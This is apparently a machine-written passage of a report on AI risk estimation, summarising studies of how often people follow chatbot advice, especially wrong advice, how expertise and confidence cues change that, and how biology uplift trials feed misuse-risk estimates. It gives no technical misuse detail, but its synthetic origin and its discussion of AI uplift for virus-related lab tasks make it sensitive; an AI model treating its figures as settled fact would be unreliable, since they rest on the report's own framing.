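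## How often people act on chatbot advice, sound or wrong

Most of the experiments in the last two sections measured how much people changed an estimate on a screen. Assessing harm also requires evidence about what people do in their own lives after talking to a chatbot, and what they do when the chatbot is wrong. Almost all the real-life evidence concerns sound advice, while wrong advice has been studied mostly in short online tasks with little at stake.

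### How many people say they followed the advice

The best real-life evidence comes from a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported whether they had followed the advice.

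Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies.

People did not seem much more cautious when their problems were serious. Participants with problems of intermediate severity were the most likely to follow the advice. Those who called their problem very severe were the least likely, but 62% of them still said they had followed it.

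The researchers also had an AI grader rate the stakes of the main advice in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. They found no detectable link between the stakes and whether people followed the advice, and more than 60% of those given high-stakes advice followed it. However, the estimated link was negative and its 95% interval only just included zero, so people may be modestly less likely to follow advice when the stakes are higher. Most participants asked about fairly low-stakes matters, so the trial is weak evidence about decisions such as stopping a medication.

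The eight groups with personal problems differed in the instructions and information that GPT-4o received. Neither telling it to suggest specific actions nor telling it to put safety first detectably changed how many people followed its advice. Giving it the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed it from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. People who discussed health followed it most often (73.0%), followed by those who discussed relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%). All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the analysis by topic must have counted participants differently from the overall analysis. An analyst can use the ranking of the topics but shouldn't combine their rates with the overall rate.

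### Why 75.6% is not wrong-advice uptake

The trial used a second AI model to check each of GPT-4o's messages for harmful advice before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o had to replace any message that was flagged. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it means the trial has no data on how often people follow wrong advice.

Removing the filter would not have solved the problem. Luettgau and colleagues reviewed the flagged messages and found that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. A rate of 75% measured on 22 people has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The overall figure would not have helped either, because it would have differed by only about one point between all 22 following the harmful advice and none following it. Any study of ordinary conversations with a mostly reliable chatbot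 will have this difficulty.

A participant who said yes may also have followed only part of the advice. Suppose a conversation contains five suggestions, one of them harmful, and a user follows two chosen at random. She would truthfully say that she followed the advice, but there is only a 40% chance that she followed the harmful suggestion. If every participant who said yes had behaved like this, about 30% of participants (75.6% × 40%) would have followed the harmful suggestion.

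The participants may have exaggerated too. For NHS 111, the figure was 80% in self-reports but 49% in records. Reducing 75.6% in the same proportion would give about 46%, though this is only a rough check.

Every group received advice, so the results don't show how many people acted because of the chatbot. Someone who told GPT-4o that she wanted to exercise more might have started that week anyway. The hobby group isn't a suitable baseline because its participants received advice about hobbies, much of it presumably easy and pleasant to follow. The 16-point gap between the groups shows only that people more often report following advice about problems than about hobbies.

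The trial also tested whether people benefited. Participants who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. High uptake of sound advice therefore doesn't guarantee a large benefit, at least on general measures of well-being, which matters when a developer weighs the good from sound advice against the harm from wrong advice.

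### Repeated conversations

The British participants had one conversation each, but many people consult a chatbot every day. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their stated uptake of the advice rose over time, whether or not the chatbot was personalised. They also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. A figure from a single session may therefore be too low for regular users, although this experiment measured what people said about the advice, not what they did in their relationships.

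After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot reported lower uptake than people with an ordinary one, the opposite of personalisation's effect in the British trial. The gap roughly halved by the fifth day for the group whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire they had filled in. The group whose chatbot drew on earlier conversations also reported lower uptake on the first day, when there were no earlier conversations to use. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's instructions for personalising its answers may explain the difference.

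Because two trials had conflicting results, an analyst shouldn't raise the uptake figure just because a product has a memory feature. It is better to compare users of the same product with the feature on and off.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran a small test of over-reliance. At the end of the study, participants saw AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the other participants.

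### When the chatbot promotes the worse option

Researchers can directly measure how often people follow wrong advice if they control the advice and the mistakes do little harm. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) did this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* with a choice between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. One fund charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and 3%. The first fund is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units per period, and the second is better for anyone who invests more, however the index performs. Participants chose the amount first, so every choice of fund had a right answer.

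Some participants chose a fund without advice. Others had to consult either a human adviser or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which newer models have since surpassed. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote. Human advisers earned a bonus if the investor chose that fund. In one version, the chatbot supposedly belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice.

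| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Share of good choices lost to bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 46% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% | 45% |
| Layperson | 80.1% | 48.8% | 23% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 40% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund, which is the baseline for the last column. With bad advice from the ordinary chatbot, only 34.4% did. That is a drop of 29.3 points, or 46% of the baseline.

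When the ordinary chatbot promoted the worse fund, 65.6% of people chose it. But 36.3% chose that fund without any advice, so the chatbot raised the share by 29.3 percentage points. An evaluator who reported the 65.6% wrong-advice uptake as the chatbot's effect would be reporting more than twice the actual effect.

Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. The warning gave them a reason to be suspicious, but they could not correct for the bias because they did not know which fund would earn the bonus. A notice that names the sponsored product might work better. A developer who expects a disclosure to make users less likely to follow advice should test the exact notice.

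The chatbot was also more persuasive than the laypeople, whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors received professional advice. When both promoted the worse fund, the difference between the chatbot and the professionals was not statistically significant.

Being likely to choose well without advice gave people little protection against bad advice. Greubel and colleagues looked separately at participants who had invested at least 67 units. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose the better fund, but only 48.4% did so when the ordinary chatbot promoted the worse one. Among people who had invested less, the share fell from 28.1% to 15.8%. Good choices fell by about 45% in both groups, so the increase in mistakes was over three times as large in the group that chose better without advice. This is only indirect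 evidence about expertise, since some people in that group may have just picked the fund with the lower percentage fee.

The participants had little reason to resist the advice, since under the payment rules choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average. They sent the adviser one message more often than any other number. Someone investing her pension might ask more questions or compare the fees herself. The chatbot was also trying to persuade people, as a sponsored assistant might. The 46% may therefore be too high for a chatbot that makes an honest mistake and mentions the other side of the argument.

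### When people would otherwise say "I don't know"

The investors had to choose a fund, but people with medical or legal questions can often wait until they know more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether a chatbot's answer makes people less willing to wait. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did.

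In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Condition in the last experiment | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
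| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns. With no money at stake, showing the AI's answer raised the share of wrong answers by 54 points, while "I don't know" answers fell by 34 points and correct answers by 20. Most of the added errors therefore came from people who would otherwise have given no answer. A test that counts only switches from a right answer to a wrong one would miss them. The equivalent mistake with a health chatbot would be to count users who abandon a good plan but not those who had no plan and would otherwise have asked a pharmacist.

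In the condition with money at stake, the added harm can be calculated in full, including the baseline. People without AI lost an average of 0.7 cents per question, because they were right 27% of the time and wrong 34% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer lost an average of 6.5 cents, so the wrong advice added 5.8 cents of harm per question.

Money made people only slightly more careful. In the previous experiment, where participants could choose whether to consult the AI, they consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.27 when it was not. Money also made them decline to answer more often, though still much less often than people without AI.

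On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence in an earlier experiment in the series averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake. This added confidence could make people more likely to act on AI advice outside the laboratory, because someone who feels sure of an answer has less reason to check it first.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not report how often people copied the AI's answer, and some participants probably gave wrong answers of their own, so 92% is an upper limit on how often people followed wrong advice in that condition. The experiments also used a model that was weak on these questions, and newer models answered most of them correctly. A model's accuracy affects how often it gives wrong advice, which is a separate factor in the formula from how people respond to that advice. The subject matter is a more important limit, because people have little personal knowledge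 of obscure film details, whereas a patient knows her own symptoms and may notice that an answer doesn't fit.

### How well people tell wrong advice from right

The experiments on funds and films can't show whether people become suspicious when a usually reliable adviser makes a mistake. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to decide whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded. The researchers selected the cars so that 25% of the advice was wrong.

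Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials. In 9.7% of all trials, they overrode wrong advice, and in 20.8%, they overrode right advice. The rates of uptake follow by subtraction:

| Advice | Share of all trials | Overridden | Followed | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | 20.8% | 54.2% | 54.2 ÷ 75 = 72% |
| Wrong | 25% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.3 ÷ 25 = 61% |

People followed wrong advice about 15% less often than right advice. In Yaniv's experiment on historical dates, people gave misleading advice a little under a fifth less weight than helpful advice. In both cases, discounting bad advice gave people only a little protection against it.

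Even this small difference may not mean that people noticed the AI's mistakes. Participants didn't give their own opinion before seeing the advice, so "followed" includes people who would have reached the same verdict alone. Suppose, for illustration, that participants would have judged 60% of both sets of cars correctly without help. They would have agreed with 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice by coincidence. The right advice would have changed the minds of 12 of the remaining 40 people in every 100, or 30%. The wrong advice would have changed the minds of 21 of the remaining 60, or 35%. In that case, people would be no better at resisting wrong advice than right advice, and the gap between 61% and 72% would come entirely from what they already knew about cars.

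Overriding the AI also lowered participants' accuracy overall. They were right in 63.9% of trials, but would have been right in 75% if they had always followed its advice. A warning that made people reject both sound and wrong advice more often would probably have lowered their accuracy further.

Participants followed the AI's advice more often when they saw more detail. When they saw only its verdict, they followed 56% of wrong advice and 68% of right advice. When they also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, each with an explanation, they followed 65% of wrong advice and 77% of right advice. The increase for wrong advice is less certain because it is based on fewer trials, but the extra detail showed no sign of helping people spot mistakes.

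Medical advice may be even harder to judge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used questions patients had posted on an American telemedicine site. Four doctors rated a language model's answers for accuracy. People without medical training then read some of these answers and some that doctors had written. They could identify the source only about half the time, no better than guessing.

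In a second experiment, 96 participants judged the answers without being told the source. They rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They also said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy answers, including some that were potentially harmful and some that would have led them to seek unnecessary care.

This is good evidence that laypeople can't reliably recognise a poor medical answer by reading it, but it doesn't measure how often people follow chatbot advice. Participants said only what they would intend to do, and the symptoms were other people's. The low-accuracy group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones, since an answer could be placed there if three doctors rated its accuracy "maybe" and the fourth "yes". The section on testing the estimate describes an Oxford study in which people used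 chatbots to work through medical scenarios.

People may follow bad advice more readily than good advice when it suits them. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, compared AI-generated and human-written advice in a task where participants could earn more by lying. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person, encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, but encouraging honesty did not make them more honest. An analyst should therefore not assume that people always follow wrong advice less often than advice in general. For example, a user who wants to skip a tedious treatment or hide income from the tax office may need little encouragement.

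### What surveys add

KFF, an American health policy organisation, found in its poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice. Some, especially younger adults, had trouble affording or getting health care.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) presents a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Some had used chatbots to help diagnose themselves, and others to learn more about laboratory results or something a doctor had told them. Nearly all who used chatbots for health found the information helpful.

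These answers help in choosing a baseline. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test already has a doctor who may catch a mistake, while someone who diagnoses herself because she can't afford an appointment may have nobody to do so. A developer could ask its own users the same questions and estimate uptake separately for each group.

But none of this shows what people did afterwards. Survey respondents also rarely know whether the advice was right. Maria, who took ibuprofen for a week on a chatbot's advice, would probably have called the answer helpful, because her back felt better and she couldn't see any effect on the baby. A survey that asked "Did you follow the advice?" would have the same problem as the British trial, because nearly all the advice respondents had received would be sound.

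A better survey would ask respondents to share the conversation and report what they did next. Clinicians could then grade the advice, and the researchers could calculate how often people acted on the wrong answers. They would still need a very large sample, because if 2% of answers were harmful, 10,000 respondents would provide about 200 cases.

### A starting value for wrong-advice uptake

For a choice that takes little effort, such as taking a tablet or picking a product, 60 to 65% is a reasonable starting value. The car and fund experiments found 61% and 65.6%, although the tasks were very different. A range of 50 to 90% covers most of the uncertainty. The low end is close to the result for lay human advisers in the fund experiment, and the high end to the upper limit in the film experiments. Values near the high end suit questions that users can't judge for themselves.

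Uptake is probably lower for actions that take effort. If 65% of people decide to follow the advice but only 53% of those carry it out, as in the studies of health behaviour, about 34% of people act on it.

The analyst still has to subtract the baseline from all these figures, unless she knows how many users had a safe plan and applies a switching rate to those users instead. The fund experiment suggests a rate of about 46%.

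These values would greatly change the earlier example of a chatbot that gives 20,000 harmful answers about medicines a month. That example used an invented uptake of 25%, which led to 200 injuries, or 150 after subtracting the baseline. With an uptake of 65%, 13,000 users would act on the advice and 520 would be injured. If the baseline grew in proportion to the number of users who act, it would rise from 50 injuries to 130, and the chatbot would add 390 a month.

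## Adjusting for what users know and can do

The starting value of 60 to 65% for uptake of wrong advice comes mostly from ordinary people doing short online tasks. A product for nurses, electricians or programmers has different users. Expertise affects how much advice people take, how well they tell wrong advice from right, and whether they can carry out the advice. An analyst who assumes that experts are safer can rank user groups by risk in the wrong order.

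Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous instructions for wiring an outdoor socket to 100 laypeople and 100 electricians. All the numbers are invented.

| | Laypeople | Electricians |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take the chatbot's advice | 80 | 60 |
| Of those, fail to notice the mistake | 90%, leaving 72 | 50%, leaving 30 |
| Of those, able to finish the job | 25%, leaving 18 | 90%, leaving 27 |

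The electricians are more sceptical and better at spotting the mistake, but they install a larger number of dangerous sockets because most of the laypeople can't finish the job. If the advice were to take the wrong tablet, everyone could carry it out, and 72 laypeople would act on it compared with 30 electricians. Unfinished work can also be dangerous, so the analyst should treat the failed attempts that 54 laypeople might make as a separate outcome with its own severity.

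### How much advice experts take

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 American national security professionals. Both groups guessed a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. As in the experiments on songs and attraction, the advice was the same whether participants were told it came from people or an algorithm.

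The laypeople gave more weight to the algorithm than to other people. The professionals gave little weight to either, which made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the laypeople did better with advice from the algorithm.

This doesn't show that experts are good at resisting wrong advice. Two of the three forecasts they received were reasonable, and the third gave only a 12% chance to an event that happened. The accuracy comparison combined all three, so we can't tell from it how either group treated the bad forecast.

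Although the professionals gave advice little weight on average, they sometimes adopted it outright. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data with the model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. They found that both laypeople and professionals were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm, which matters most for harm with a danger point.

### Whether senior doctors resist wrong advice

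Medicine has the best evidence on whether expertise helps people recognise wrong AI advice. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but some doctors were told that they came from an AI.

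*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI. Its first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 trainee radiologists to decide what to do about 15 invented breast cases. Each trainee saw written findings and an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which the researchers had made badly wrong in about half the cases.

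| Task | Result | Less experienced doctors | More experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Doctors who gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong | 41.7% | 27.5% |
| Mammograms | Correct ratings with right advice, then with wrong advice | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 82.3%, then 45.5% |
| Written breast cases | Correct decisions with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77.3%, then 45.3% | 90.7%, then 89.3% |

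Experienced doctors did better with wrong advice in all three studies, but the size of their advantage varied. The mammogram experiment is the most useful for measuring resistance to wrong advice, because experienced and inexperienced doctors did almost equally well when the advice was right. Accuracy among doctors with moderate experience fell from 81.3% with right advice to 24.8% with wrong advice, so some experience gave little protection. In the study of written cases, wrong advice hardly reduced the senior trainees' accuracy, but there were only ten of them. In the X-ray study, radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better, so the radiologists' advantage may have come mostly from being better at reading X-rays, with or without advice.

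Doubt didn't always stop doctors from following wrong advice. The junior trainees' median confidence in the AI fell only from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale when its estimate was wrong, while the senior trainees' fell from 5 to 1. In the X-ray study, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the advice affected their diagnoses no less.

These studies compare wrong advice with right advice, so the drop in accuracy includes both the damage the wrong advice did and the help the right advice would have given. Measuring the damage alone requires knowing what the doctors would have decided without advice.

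*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The AI used Llama 4 Scout, which is no longer a leading model. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer 35% of the time. The equivalent figure for the ordinary chatbot in the fund experiment was 46%, so these specialists may have been only modestly harder to mislead than members of the public. However, the tasks were very different, and the 35% comes from just 48 decisions.

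The doctors abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 cases when they thought none did. Checking sources seems to be a large part of how experts catch mistakes, and it can fail when a source looks convincing. However, the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and some may have judged generously because they already believed the answer.

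### Trials with language models

Doctors trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

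That difference is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors didn't affect the other cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those doctors, their average loss on the flawed cases was about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7).

Product design can help users handle flawed advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI received deliberately flawed advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Some also saw information about the model's accuracy and a rating of each recommendation from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. Uptake measured without this information could therefore be too high an estimate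 for a product that shows it.

Some studies report much lower rates of harm because they divide by all cases, not just those with wrong advice, so their rates don't measure wrong-advice uptake. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so they adopted 10% of its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also divides by all assessments, reporting that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560, or about 7%.

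Other results are more reassuring. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, no doctor went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 1,680 attempts. To estimate how often doctors resist wrong advice, an analyst would also need to know how often a doctor who was right saw a wrong suggestion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in real clinics. Notes by doctors who had received an AI's assessment were nearly indistinguishable from notes by doctors who had not, which suggests that laboratory experiments may overstate how much doctors defer to AI in practice.

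Less experienced doctors can also gain the most from good advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists showed no clear gain. A hospital that stops junior doctors from using an AI to protect them from its mistakes could therefore lose most of the AI's benefit.

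### Self-rated knowledge and tested knowledge

Asking users how much they know is easier than testing them, but their answers may predict different behaviour than test scores do. In Logg and colleagues' experiment with professionals, people who said they were more familiar with algorithms took less advice, whether it came from people or from an algorithm. Scores on a numeracy test were instead linked to the choice of adviser, with lower scorers showing less of a preference for the algorithm over people.

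Job titles are also an imperfect guide to skill. On a scale from 1 to 7, the national security professionals rated how often they made forecasts at work at 3.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for the online workers. But when both groups received advice from people, the professionals were no more accurate than the online workers. Their low uptake may therefore have come from confidence or professional habit rather than an ability to recognise bad forecasts.

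Doing well without advice doesn't guarantee protection from bad advice, as the fund experiment showed. Knowing about AI is different from knowing the subject, and it doesn't guarantee protection either. The doctors in Pakistan had studied AI and still followed its errors.

A developer can measure the relevant skill by giving users a few pieces of advice in their own field, some of them wrong, and recording which they accept. If that isn't possible, a short test of the subject is better than asking users to rate themselves. The developer should use the results to sort users into groups, and should not assume that a high score means low uptake.

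### Users who intend harm

Most people who follow harmful advice would avoid it if they recognised the danger. A user who intends harm wants the act to succeed, so uptake for this user means attempting and completing the act. The main danger then comes from accurate advice, and a mistake may cause the attempt to fail. Such a user is therefore more dangerous if they can tell right advice from wrong.

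Lack of skill often limits these users, and AI can supply some of what they lack. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave a random selection of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI for ordinary work tasks. AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. The gains were generally larger among apprentices who knew more about AI.

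An uplift trial measures this kind of effect. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same task, time and equipment. One group can use AI and the internet, while the baseline group can use only the internet. Assessors who don't know who had AI then judge whether each person succeeded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies that AI improves performance, which a trial may not find.

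*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that represented stages of producing a virus. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025, with some safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people in that group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

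The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore combined results across all the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced that chance or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

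AI helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference may be partly because a chatbot can't provide hands-on skill, but a reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that bad advice also contributed.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reconstructed one of the tasks from the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as completing the planning stage, of whom only 12 (21%) finished the task. According to the notebooks, just 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 41% of those finished. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

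The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence that current models give novices little help. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, similarly warns biosecurity specialists against relying on inexperience to stop attackers. An essay by a co-author of the trial, published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), adds that trials may underestimate what AI makes possible because participants are slow to learn how to use it well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask for help. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared during it.

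### From a trial result to a probability

Risk models turn a trial result into a yearly estimate with the same structure as the cyberattack model described earlier:

expected successes per year = people who try × attempts per person × chance that an attempt succeeds

The analyst estimates what each factor would be without AI, then uses the trial to adjust the chance of success. In this example, the numbers of attempts and the 1% chance of success without AI are invented, but the 1.42-fold increase comes from Hong and colleagues.

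| Case | Attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 18% |
| AI, with the same number of attempts | 20 | 1.42% | 0.28 | 25% |
| AI, with twice as many attempts | 40 | 1.42% | 0.57 | 44% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent.

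With 20 attempts, replacing 1.42 with the ends of the trial's interval gives 0.15 to 0.52 expected successes, so AI might slightly reduce the total or more than double it. The last row matters because AI may encourage more people to try. An uplift trial can't measure this effect because everyone in it has already agreed to attempt the tasks.

Analysts also need to check whether a study reports a ratio of chances or a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the computer-based study, people with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but this is a ratio of odds. A 5% chance of success has odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to a chance of 18%, or 3.6 times the original. The difference between the two ratios grows with the baseline chance. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio gives 81%, whereas multiplying the chance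 itself by 4.16 would give an impossible 208%.

A laboratory trial also differs from a real attempt in ways that no formula can account for, so analysts ask forecasters to judge how much its result should change the estimate of overall risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including specialists in biosecurity and virology and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. They asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage.

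The forecasters' median answer was 0.3% before they knew the trial's results and, among those who answered both surveys, 0.2% afterwards. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success therefore roughly doubled the original estimate. This would happen if one third of the original 0.3% depended on novices' skill and the rest did not: (0.1% × 5) + 0.2% = 0.7%. Risk from accidents in professional laboratories, for example, would not change much if novices became more capable.

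These probabilities are opinions, and the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and a quarter put it at 1% or higher. They had also overestimated how much AI would help in the trial: their median prediction was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, more than five times the actual figure. The virologists predicted 40%, so their expertise did not make them good at predicting what novices would do with AI.

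### Splitting an estimate when only one group was tested

A developer that has tested only one group of users should keep the measured value for that group and estimate the other groups separately. For each untested group, it should change only the factors that expertise is likely to affect, and give each of those factors a range that includes the tested group's value.

The mammogram experiment gives a rough adjustment for resistance to wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced correct ratings by 75% among the least experienced radiologists and by 45%, or 0.6 times as much, among the most experienced. If the untested group is more expert than the tested group, the developer can multiply the tested group's switching rate by 0.6. A range of 0.1 to 1 for this multiplier allows for both the senior trainees who were hardly affected and the possibility that expertise gives no protection. If the untested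 group is less expert, the developer can divide the rate by 0.6 to get a central value, capped at 100%.

Suppose 1,000 harmful answers reach doctors who would otherwise have made a safe decision. Junior doctors receive 700 of the answers and senior doctors receive 300. In a test, 50% of the juniors switch to the harmful option.

| | Switching rate | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors, tested | 50% | 350 |
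| Seniors, central estimate | 50% × 0.6 = 30% | 90 |
| Seniors, range | 5% to 50% | 15 to 150 |
| Total | | 440, with a range of 365 to 500 |

Each group should be weighted by its share of harmful answers, not its share of users, because experts may ask harder questions and receive more wrong answers. If senior clinicians also have sicker patients, those clinicians' decisions should be given a higher severity.

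The 0.6 adjustment doesn't apply to the ability to carry out advice. If an action takes no skill, the developer should set the success rate to 100% for everyone. Otherwise, the developer should estimate a separate rate for each group, ideally from a test or from records of how often people in that group succeed without AI.

This is especially important for misuse, where most evidence comes from novices. If a novice has a 1% chance of success and a trained person has a 20% chance, a 1.42-fold increase adds 0.42 percentage points for the novice and 8.4 for the trained person. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic biological training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers, so 8.4 points could be an underestimate. If trained people account for most of the estimated harm even when the developer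 assumes the same relative increase for both groups, the next trial should test trained people.

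## Adjusting for how sure the advice sounds

The chatbot told Maria plainly that she could take ibuprofen. If it had written "I'm not sure, but I think you can", she might have asked a pharmacist, as Joan did. "I'm not sure" is a confidence cue, anything in the wording or display of advice that signals how sure the adviser is. Other cues include a displayed probability, a list of sources and a warning under the answer. An estimate of harm has to account for the cues that come with wrong answers, because they affect how often people act on those answers.

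### Confident human advisers

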